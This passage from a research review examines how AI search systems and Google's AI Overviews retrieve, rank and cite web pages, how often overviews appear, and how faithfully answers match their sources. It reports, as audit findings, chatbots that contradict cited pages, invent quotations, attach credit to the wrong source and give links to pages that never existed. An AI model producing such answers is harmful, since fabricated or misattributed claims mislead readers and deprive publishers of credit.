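Some answers involve no search, so they give the user no page to open. Chen and Koudas also collected daily answers to their questions for 90 days. ChatGPT gave no citation in 31 per cent of its answers, probably in most cases because the model had not searched. Cited answers seem much rarer in everyday use. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that the analytics company Similarweb found citations in the answers to only 6.8 per cent of American desktop queries to ChatGPT in May 2026, though many of those queries were presumably requests for writing or advice.

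When the system does search, it seldom uses the user's exact words. ChatGPT split each question into about four short queries, which kept 43 per cent of the question's words. In 23 per cent of the queries it added the current year, and in 28 per cent it added a brand the user had not mentioned. As a hypothetical example, "Which internet provider is best for working from home?" might become "most reliable home internet 2026" and "Google Fiber upload speed". Gemini split each question into about three sub-questions, which stayed closer to the original and rarely added a brand.

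The added brands come partly from the model's training. Chen and Koudas asked the models, with search switched off, which brands they would recommend for each question. Brands that ChatGPT's model named without search appeared in its search queries in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for brands it did not name. What the model learned in training therefore affects which pages the system finds, as well as what it can answer without them. Someone using an ordinary search engine can see and reword a bad query, but a chat system's finished answer does not show the queries behind it. The system also writes new queries each time. Between two runs on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by less than 3 per cent and its cited pages by 15 per cent.

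For each question, these searches returned 26 pages on average, and the answer cited three of them. The user doesn't see the other 23 or how the system ranked the pages. The ranking differed greatly from Google's and Bing's. When Chen and Koudas entered ChatGPT's queries into Google, 97 per cent of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from the first 50 results. About half came from websites that did appear there, so ChatGPT often chose a different page from the same site. Pages closer in meaning to the queries tended to rank higher, but most of the ranking depended on signals Chen and Koudas could not observe.

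### From the pages to the answer

The system then places text from the pages in the model's input, where its position can affect whether the model cites it. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight sources for each of 100 questions and varied their order. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60 per cent of answers when it came first and 43 per cent when it came last. Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position.

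The model mixes the retrieved text with what it learned in training. For 46 per cent of the brand mentions that ChatGPT introduced into its answers, no cited page named the brand. Brand names also changed which products the model chose when the facts were identical. Chen and Koudas described five products in profiles of equal length, sometimes with the brand names hidden, and asked for the best three. Spectrum, a cable company, appeared in ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was shown, while Google Fiber appeared 12 points more often. A reader could not tell how much of an answer came from the pages and how much from the model's existing associations with the brand.

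Differences between the sources can disappear at this stage too. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, although some presented both sides further down. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of several systems, found that Perplexity's answers and AI Overviews gave too little coverage to cited sources with a negative tone.

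Links are the part of the process that readers can inspect. In the experiment, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned. It cited 44 per cent of the pages it ranked first, but only 3.5 per cent of those it ranked from eleventh to twentieth. In Grossman and colleagues' data, AI Overviews used about nine sources on average but displayed only three until the user clicked for more. These figures do not measure whether the cited pages support the text.

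### When only software visits the page

An agent that carries out tasks may leave the user with even less to inspect. Rondina and colleagues describe how such agents contact outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to data and tools. Another standard, Agent2Agent, lets one agent pass work to another.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four on Saturday. The agent requests the available times from a reservation service, receives them as data, books one and reports the booking. Nobody looks at the restaurant's website, which might have a notice that the kitchen closes early that week. If the agent uses a browser instead, it loads the page, and the restaurant's server may record a visit, but still nobody sees the photographs or the wine list.

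Similarly, Rondina and colleagues note that programming agents now fix faults directly in a developer's code, so the developer no longer consults Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They do not measure how often this happens.

### How often AI Overviews appear

Published estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from 8 to more than 90 per cent, mostly because researchers used different queries. Xu and colleagues took theirs from Google's daily lists of trending searches and entered them from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) used a fixed set of 11,372 English queries from existing collections, two-thirds of them questions. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) based its estimate on about 70,000 searches by 770 paid American volunteers, whose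 own searches were recorded by a browser extension. EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* reported a count by Peec AI, a company that sells tools for tracking visibility in AI answers.

| Queries | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending topics (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
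| Only the questions among those searches | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Volunteers' own searches (Agarwal and Sen) | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Sample of real users' queries (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Fixed set, run for the United States (Aral and colleagues) | 2025 | 67% |
| Commercial searches (EMARKETER) | April 2026 | 86.7% |
| "What is the politician [name] known for?" (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 93.8% |

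The form of the query explains much of the difference between 13.7 and 67 per cent. Questions made up less than 8 per cent of Xu and colleagues' searches, and only 9.5 per cent of the other searches produced an AI Overview. If two-thirds of their searches had been questions, as in the set that Aral and colleagues used, the same rates would have produced AI Overviews for about 46 per cent of all searches. Questions beginning with "how" produced an AI Overview 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those beginning with "did". Longer queries also produced AI Overviews more often, even when they were not questions.

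Subject and timing explain some of the rest. Half of the trending searches concerned sport, where the rate was below 10 per cent. Google also seems to show fewer AI Overviews while a story is developing. Grossman and colleagues found them for 4.8 per cent of topics that had started trending within the previous five days and 12.7 per cent of older ones. They also found a reason for such caution in an AI Overview that listed Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Only one of the several sources cited, a satirical Facebook post, had reported that result.

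A single rate for a whole subject, such as politics, can mislead. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for 7.5 per cent of trending political searches and thought Google might be withholding them on sensitive topics. Yet nearly every question about what a particular politician was known for produced one. Google may be withholding them for breaking political news more than for politics in general, although the wording of the questions probably mattered too.

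For ordinary use, Agarwal and Sen's 42 per cent is probably the best of these estimates, because it reflects searches that people chose to make. It covers only desktop searches in Chrome, by people willing to install tracking software. Commercial trackers had similar figures in July 2026. Similarweb's was 43 per cent and Semrush's was 48 per cent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). A year earlier, such trackers had put the share at 13 to 20 per cent.

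### The expansion between 2024 and 2025

Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in autumn 2024 and again in 2025, so any increase had to come from Google, not from changes in what people asked. In the United States, the share of queries that produced an AI Overview rose from 42 to 67 per cent. The increase was similar or larger in most of the other six countries tested in both years. Shopping queries, which had rarely produced AI Overviews, had one of the steepest rises.

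The researchers also report that AI Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229, out of 243 countries and territories. In 2024 they tested only the seven countries where Google publicly offered the feature. In most of the 229, between 55 and 70 per cent of queries produced an AI Overview, but in Iceland only 7.4 per cent did. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. Every query was in English, so the results for Japan or Brazil may not describe what most people there see.

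The largest change was in Covid queries, of which about 1 per cent produced an AI Overview in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025. The category contained only 74 queries, but Aral and colleagues ran them in several countries, and so large a change is unlikely to be chance. The share for health queries in general rose by 42 per cent over the same period, so Google had evidently treated Covid differently before. AI Overviews on Covid displayed references only half the time, compared with 92 per cent for other subjects.

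Aral and colleagues attribute the change to politics. The Biden administration had pressed online platforms to act against Covid misinformation, and Donald Trump signed an order condemning that policy on the first day of his second term. They write that exposure then jumped "almost overnight", but they collected no data between November 2024 and late August 2025, so they cannot show this. The timing also fits another explanation. Google says it limits AI Overviews on rapidly evolving topics, so it might have relaxed the restriction because information about Covid was no longer changing quickly.

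### Overlap with ordinary results

Google says AI Overviews present information backed by "top web results". Xu and colleagues checked this by comparing the websites cited in more than 7,500 AI Overviews with those on the same results page. They found that 29.8 per cent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page, and only 31.5 per cent were among its first five results. On average, the cited sites missing from the first page had slightly higher credibility scores than those that appeared there, and far fewer of them were social media platforms.

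An AI answer can cite one page of a website while the ordinary results list a different page from the same site. Grossman and colleagues therefore compared individual pages, using 11,500 queries and three Google sources: ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages in the two lists combined. AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18, or roughly three shared pages with about nine in each list. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped less, at 0.11, although both run on Gemini models.

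Chance accounts for only a small part of this. Two runs of the same query gave a similarity of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. But different search engines have never agreed very closely. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results resembled its AI Overviews more than they resembled Bing's results. Google now shows two different selections on the same page and gives the second much less space.

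### Small sites and variety

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary results did, and long-tail sites less often. Grossman and colleagues found roughly the reverse. In their study, the top 1,000 sites supplied 37.8 per cent of Google's ordinary results, 36.5 per cent of AI Overview sources and 27.9 per cent of Gemini's. The gap between ordinary results and AI Overviews was wider for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site in 52.7 per cent of ordinary searches and 40 per cent of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues also found that AI Overviews cited a wider spread of sites. The five sites cited most often in AI Overviews received 20 per cent of the citations, while the five most common sites on the results pages supplied 47 per cent of the links.

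The first two studies collected most of their data within a few months of each other, so a change at Google is unlikely to explain why their results differ. They ranked popularity with different lists, and Aral and colleagues included searches from more than 200 countries. The long-tail result from Aral's team is also hard to reconcile with another of their figures. The share of domains outside the million most popular was slightly higher for AI Overviews than for ordinary results, at 23.3 against 21.2 per cent. Averaging over queries instead of domains may explain this, but the discrepancy makes the long-tail result less certain. It is not yet clear whether AI Overviews favour large or small sites overall, and a citation doesn't guarantee a visit.

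Aral and colleagues also found less varied information in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. They used a language model to represent each piece of text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then measured the average distance between the sentences or bullet points in an AI Overview, and between the extracts under the links in ordinary results. The average distance was smaller for AI Overviews on every subject. This remained true when software paraphrased the texts for a random sample of about a quarter of the queries, to remove differences in style.

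This is partly what one would expect from any summary, since its sentences should be about the same thing. A result about rice pudding would add variety to a page about storing rice without helping anyone who wants to know how long rice keeps. The measure can't distinguish that kind of variety from a real disagreement between food agencies. *User First Intelligence*, a review of search measurements, describes contrary evidence from a study by Kirsten and colleagues, in which five generative systems covered about as many topics as Google's ordinary results, though they found their information in different places.

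### Whether the cited sources are credible

Aral and colleagues concluded that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search, while Xu and colleagues reported the opposite. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, which sort news sites into high, medium and low credibility, and combined the medium and low groups. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

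Xu and colleagues suggested that broad categories had masked differences between sites. But AI Overviews still scored higher when they repeated their analysis with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. A third measure, based on links between news sites, showed no clear difference. The choice of ratings therefore does not seem to explain the disagreement.

A more likely explanation is that the groups compared different things. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search. Half of those led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14 per cent of AI Overview citations. Grossman and colleagues counted only the ordinary results, about nine per page. Aral and colleagues used the same data service as Grossman and colleagues, so their pages probably had closer to nine links than 32. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the top of the page,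 their result reversed.

| Links compared with the AI Overview | Average score, AI Overview sources | Average score, first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The queries mattered as well. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which bring up many news sites. These ratings cover news sites, so they could score 60 per cent of AI Overview citations. Aral and colleagues asked mostly general questions and could score only 19 per cent, so their conclusion doesn't cover the other four-fifths of sources. The sources behind an AI Overview are about as credible as the first few search links, or slightly less so. They look more credible only when compared with links further down, which fewer people open.

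For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found only a small difference in source credibility between ordinary search and generative systems. Sites with medium or low credibility ratings made up 10.6 per cent of rated sources in ordinary results, 11.4 per cent in AI Overviews and 15 per cent in Gemini. Both generative systems cited government sites less often than ordinary search did, and Gemini relied more on Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans.

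### ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini

Studies of other systems disagree even on how many sources those systems cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited several systems, and *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compared their answers to five kinds of demanding questions, such as high-risk decisions and requests with many conditions.

| Average sources per answer | ChatGPT | Gemini or Google | Perplexity |
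|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* | 3.4–9.2 | 8.9–14.5 | 13.1–17.7 |

The very low figure for Perplexity comes from its API, where 96 per cent of answers to the home internet questions had no link. The model, the settings and the type of question evidently matter more than the name of the product, so it is risky to generalise from a single study about which sources ChatGPT or Perplexity tends to use.

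Chatbots also differ in the kinds of source they cite. In Chen and Koudas's data, 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' own websites, while 83 per cent of Gemini's went to third parties, with Reddit alone receiving 13 per cent. Earlier experiments reported in *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior* (2025) found that AI search engines as a group favoured independent sites over companies' own pages and almost ignored social media. ChatGPT's preference for providers' own sites and Gemini's use of Reddit contradict those findings.

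Publishers can also keep themselves out of some answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, although Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews both did. All 21 had used a Google setting to opt their pages out of Gemini. The setting isn't supposed to affect AI Overviews, yet sites that used it also appeared there less often than in ordinary results, and the comparison doesn't establish why.

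Some of the cited pages may have been written by a language model. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports an audit of 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in which a detector classed about 16 per cent of the unique sources as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figure is a rough guide. If it is approximately right, some generated answers summarise other generated text, and a reader who opens a cited source may find that it has no human author.

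### Publishers' attempts to be cited

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing web pages so that generated answers cite them or use more of their text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes between these aims, because a page can supply much of an answer's wording or merely receive a link. Consultants commonly advise publishers to add FAQs, summary boxes, author details and schema markup (code that labels a page's contents for software).

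Some evidence appears to support this advice. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior* examined how page features relate to citations in several engines and called structured features a key determinant of whether an engine cites a page. Chen and Koudas found similar associations when they compared pages across websites. Pages with a list of frequently asked questions had 18 per cent more citations, and pages with a summary box had 21 per cent more.

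The associations disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, where none of the recommended features made a statistically clear difference. A famous site might add question lists to most of its pages and also get many citations because it is famous. Comparing its pages with those of an obscure site would then make the lists look effective, even if the famous site's pages did equally well without them. Chen and Koudas found this pattern in their data, where question lists were almost twice as common on the most cited quarter of websites as on the least cited quarter. They got the same result with a second set of questions, about business software from small companies.

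The results supported one piece of advice, which was to make a page's title or one of its paragraphs closely resemble the questions people ask. Each standard deviation (a typical difference between pages) of closer resemblance went with roughly 15 per cent more citations. Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same site, while how often and how high a page appeared in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32 per cent. Publishers can't see those searches, which also change over time. These findings are associations, since the researchers did not edit any pages to test the effect. The questions also came from organisations that used the researchers' own monitoring service.

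Well-known brands have an advantage that page design cannot easily provide, because the model may add their names to its searches or mention them from memory. Small software companies depended much more than large internet providers on independent pages that named them. In ChatGPT's answers, a citation to such a page multiplied the odds that the company appeared by about 40 for the small software companies and about four for the large providers. A small company may therefore gain more from an independent review than from redesigning its own website.

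Grossman and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that publishers can optimise reliably. A page that does well in AI Overviews may do badly in Gemini, since the two share so few sources. The sources in AI Overviews also changed considerably more than those in ordinary results when the researchers abbreviated a word or removed a question mark. Earlier tests had found that rewriting a page could make it more prominent in an answer, but a publisher first has to get its page into the set the model uses, and Chen and Koudas note that those tests supplied the model with a fixed set.

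News publishers are experimenting anyway. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a Reuters Institute report that found no settled method. Axios, an American news site, tests questions readers might ask and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. Jessie Willms of the Guardian advises publishers to get the basics of ordinary search optimisation right first. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, has seen "countless playbooks" that contradict each other. He thinks local outlets may have an advantage where few other sources can answer a question. He also suggests publishers could use frequent citations as a bargaining point with AI companies, even if those citations bring few visitors.

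## Whether answers match and credit their sources

A citation is worth little to a publisher if the answer misrepresents the page, and it can mislead a reader who takes the link as proof. A reader who doesn't open the page depends on the answer for both the information and the name of its source. Claim fidelity is the degree to which the cited pages support the statements in a generated answer. Credit is separate, because an accurate answer can still name the wrong source or none.

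### Four kinds of failure

In an invented example, someone asks an answer engine about visiting a lighthouse. It retrieves several pages and writes: "The lighthouse is open from April to October. Children under eight climb free. There is free parking at the gate. A retired keeper saved the original lamp from a scrapyard in 1974. The café closes at four." The first two sentences link to the lighthouse's website, the third to a tourist board and the fourth to a travel blog. The last sentence has no link.

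| Claim | What the pages contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open from April to October | The lighthouse's site gives the same months | Supported |
| Children under eight climb free | The lighthouse's site bars children under eight from the stairs | Contradiction |
| Free parking at the gate | The tourist board's page does not mention parking | Missing support |
| A retired keeper saved the lamp | The blog has the story, but its author copied it from a local newspaper that had interviewed the keeper | Misattribution |
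| The café closes at four | The system found this on the café's own site, which it did not cite | Uncredited source |

The contradiction could lead a family with a six-year-old to make a wasted trip. The parking may well be free, so the unsupported claim isn't necessarily wrong, but the link doesn't help readers confirm it. The claims about the lamp and the café are correct, but the newspaper and the café get neither credit nor visitors. A reader who opened every link would discover the contradiction and the missing support. She would probably not discover that the blogger had copied the story, and nothing on the screen would lead her to the café's site.

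Some real contradictions are more serious. Aral and colleagues describe one that University of Washington researchers noticed in Google's AI results. The answer attributed a fourfold risk of infection to women who had had an abortion, but the study it referred to had found that risk in women who had decided against one.

### Checking the claims in AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues tested claim fidelity on the AI Overviews from their trending searches. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions and advice. For example, it split an answer about the 2026 American football draft into 13 claims, covering the city, the dates, the starting time of each round and the broadcast channels. Given the text of the cited pages, the model then assigned each claim one of five labels. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI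 Overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page supports it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page had 2023) |
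| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page described a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0 per cent of all claims. The cited pages contradicted the claim or one another for 4.1 per cent of claims, and the retrieved text did not address the claim for 7.0 per cent. An average AI Overview contained about 13 claims, and 42 per cent of AI Overviews had no unsupported claims. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22 per cent of answers that long would have none, so they probably cluster in certain answers.

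These labels detect contradictions and missing support better than failures to credit the right source. A claim passed if any of the cited pages contained it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. The story of the lighthouse lamp would have passed because the blog contained it. The café's closing time would have counted as omitted, as would claims that the model had made up. The "vague" label is also fairly lenient. An answer that takes the US Department of Agriculture's general storage time for leftovers and applies it to rice would probably count as supported.

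### How far to trust the 11 per cent

Because one language model was judging another's work, Xu and colleagues had two people check 100 of the verdicts, 20 for each label, and they agreed with 98. Both mistakes were too generous, one among the "clear" verdicts and one among the "vague". If one in 20 of all the claims that passed was unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 11 to about 15 per cent, though a single error in 20 is weak evidence for that correction. The model also missed about 17 per cent of the facts in a sample of answers. From the answer about the football draft, it extracted only three of the four television channels. The study can't show whether the pages supported the missed facts more or less often than the rest.

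Incomplete retrieval, by contrast, inflates the unsupported share. The researchers did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, so a claim that Google had taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. About 60 per cent of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted were in AI Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3 per cent. This assumption is too favourable to Google, because a video can support a claim that is missing from the other pages but cannot remove a contradiction in one of them. Counting only the omitted claims among them as supported would give a share of about 6.7 per cent.

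Pages also change between the search and the check. For weather queries, Google took temperatures and wind speeds from its own data feeds, and the forecast pages it cited had new figures by the time the researchers' crawler fetched them. The cited pages supported only 48 per cent of claims in the climate category, most of which concerned the weather, although many were presumably right when Google displayed them. In the other 18 categories, after the researchers excluded similar live queries, support ranged from 86 to 95 per cent and was highest for health. With all these corrections, the unsupported share of claims for trending searches is probably between 5 and 15 per cent.

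Xu and colleagues describe source quality and claim fidelity as largely independent but report no statistic for this. Their figures by topic suggest the two may be related. The five topics with the best-supported claims all had sources of above-average credibility, while technology, shopping, and jobs and education, all among the worst supported, had sources of below-average credibility.

Good sources do not ensure faithful claims. A New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him as a member, but reported that there was no record of his induction. No better source was available, so choosing sources more carefully would not have prevented the error.

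### A stricter test with harder questions

The newspaper had asked Oumi, a company that makes software for detecting unsupported claims, to test AI Overviews. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. AI Overviews answered correctly 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent of the time in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

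Support for the claims was much weaker. Oumi could examine the citations of 1,609 answers from the later round. The cited sources supported only 67 per cent of the claims, and 39 per cent of the answers were both correct and fully supported.

Differences in method could explain why Oumi found support for 67 per cent of claims and Xu and colleagues for 89 per cent. Many links in an AI Overview lead to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the claims with those passages alone, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Oumi also used questions from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which tend to concern events that many outlets have just reported. Oumi's figure is closer to the experience of a reader who follows a link and reads only the highlighted passage, though the rest of the page might support the claim.

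Oumi also compared the two Gemini models on 158 questions for which it had usable answers from both. Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 per cent of the total, although accuracy improved. A newer model can therefore be right more often while its answers become harder to check. But the sample is small, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that such checks are necessary. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It has also changed the model again since Oumi and Xu's team ran their tests.

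Google's summaries are not unusually bad compared with those of other systems. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of medical answers from several language models with web access. Even for one of the best systems, the cited sources did not support roughly 30 per cent of the claims.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC (2025) used journalists rather than software to rate answers. In May and June 2025, staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of four chat assistants. They worked in 14 languages and rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacked) and whether the answer gave enough context.

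The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Problems with sourcing were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent. The assistants were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how they handled sources.

| Share of answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
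| Of any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| With sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |

The wording of the questions probably made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and Gemini often named the requested outlet without linking to it. Its answer about the Los Angeles fires credited the main points to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there. Evaluators noted wrong or uncheckable credits of this kind in 54 per cent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 per cent of any other assistant's. The wording cannot explain all of Gemini's sourcing problems, though, since 42 per cent of its answers had no link to a specific page.

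The journalists' examples include all four failures. Gemini contradicted its source when it described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity credited the German news programme Tagesschau with calling Orbán's rule authoritarian, but the cited report did not describe it that way. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. Perplexity also named five supposed children of Vladimir Putin without giving a source.

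Some links led to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that, on divisive subjects, readers who tried such a link might think NRK had quietly removed a report. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research but do not support the text. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had significant problems with the wording or attribution. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered another.

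When a chatbot credits a page that repeats a claim instead of the original source, the error is harder to spot because the linked page does contain the claim. Radio-Canada found that 58 per cent of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages, and CBC pointed out that Wikipedia often draws on broadcasters' reporting. In one case, Gemini credited a statement about Elon Musk to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia article attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled report in Le Monde, so a reader would have had to pay to trace the statement to its origin.

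An answer can also reproduce its source faithfully and still be wrong. In 2025, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini used a satirical radio sketch as evidence of whether Musk had made a Nazi salute. Software that compares claims with their source pages could pass statements like these, but the journalists recognised that the sources were unsuitable.

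In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent six months later. However, the later figure was based on only 237 answers, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some products in the meantime. The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3 per cent in the first BBC round to 0.5 per cent in the international study. This may have introduced errors where a refusal would have been better.

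Deciding which problems are significant takes judgement, and these judges worked for organisations whose material was at stake and which want regulators to act. Their figures also depend on the questions asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

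The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), which covered the organisation's call in July 2026 for rules on AI and news, still cited the 2025 results. The companies have since replaced the models tested, so 45 per cent is a poor estimate for current assistants.

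### Tracing a quotation to its source

Earlier tests at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism focused on misattribution. In 2024 its researchers asked ChatGPT's new search function to identify the sources of 200 quotations. According to Aral and colleagues, it gave a confident wrong answer for 146 of them (73 per cent). The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) covered eight AI search engines. Aral and colleagues report that 60 per cent of the news sources in that test were wrong overall, and 94 per cent for xAI's chatbot Grok.

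Finding the original source of a quotation is harder than citing a page already in the model's input. The system has to locate one particular article, perhaps among many copies, and some publishers block its crawler. The Tow Center's percentages therefore do not apply to answers in general.

Later systems have mostly done better, though in different tests. In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, 10 to 15 per cent of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity had significant sourcing problems, compared with 47 per cent of Gemini's. In Chen and Koudas's 2026 experiment, ChatGPT's model cited only pages that its searches had returned, which suggests that invented links have become less common. A real link can still be attached to the wrong sentence or lead to a copy of the original page.

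### Sources that never appear

Uncredited use is the hardest failure to measure, because only the company that runs the system can see everything the model received. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may draw on parts of a page outside the highlighted passage, or on sources that users never see. Google's weather answers are a fairly clear case of this, because the figures came from a data feed but the links led to ordinary forecast pages.

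The number of pages a system retrieves is a poor guide to how many influenced its answer. ChatGPT found many pages that it did not cite in Chen and Koudas's experiment, but some may have been irrelevant or repeated what the cited pages contained. Even if a sentence on an uncited page closely matched the answer, that would not prove that the model had used it, because the model could have learned the same fact in training.

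Systems also credit sources that their answers don't draw on. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them in the text. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Publishers that count their citations could mistake these for evidence that their reporting shaped the answer, and could miss cases where a model used their work without citing it.

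### Headlines and search extracts

People who saw only a list of links also made do with incomplete information, since they often read only the headlines and extracts. Like a generated answer, a copied extract can leave out a necessary qualification, though it can't add a claim of its own. If an extract from New Zealand's food safety advice gave only the four-day limit that applies to leftovers other than rice, it would be an accurate quotation but wrong for anyone asking about rice.

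AI summaries are sometimes less accurate than the headlines shown with them. The Miami Herald article describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but directly below it was the Daily Mail headline "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines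 to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

These questions suited chatbots because each contained a false assumption, which a chatbot can point out. A search engine looks for pages that match the user's words, so it may find the propaganda itself. The user could still find a correction among the links, but only if one ranked high enough and she read past the first headline. The chatbot has no such advantage on a question with no false assumption, such as when a lighthouse opens, and the extract from the lighthouse's own site at least gives the months as its staff wrote them.

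## What a generated answer does to clicks

The number of visits a search engine sends to other websites equals the number of searches multiplied by the average number of outside clicks per search. If people make 100 searches and open 60 outside pages, the average is 0.6. An AI Overview could raise or lower either the number of searches or the average clicks per search.

Someone who learns from an overview how long cooked rice keeps may have no reason to open a page, so clicks per search fall. But the overview also contains links, and it may mention something she wants to read more about. People may search more often if answers take less effort, or less often if one good summary saves them from rewording a query. A drop in clicks per search would not hurt publishers as a group if the number of searches rose enough to make up for it, so a study has to measure both clicks per search and the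 number of searches.

### Hiding the overview from some users

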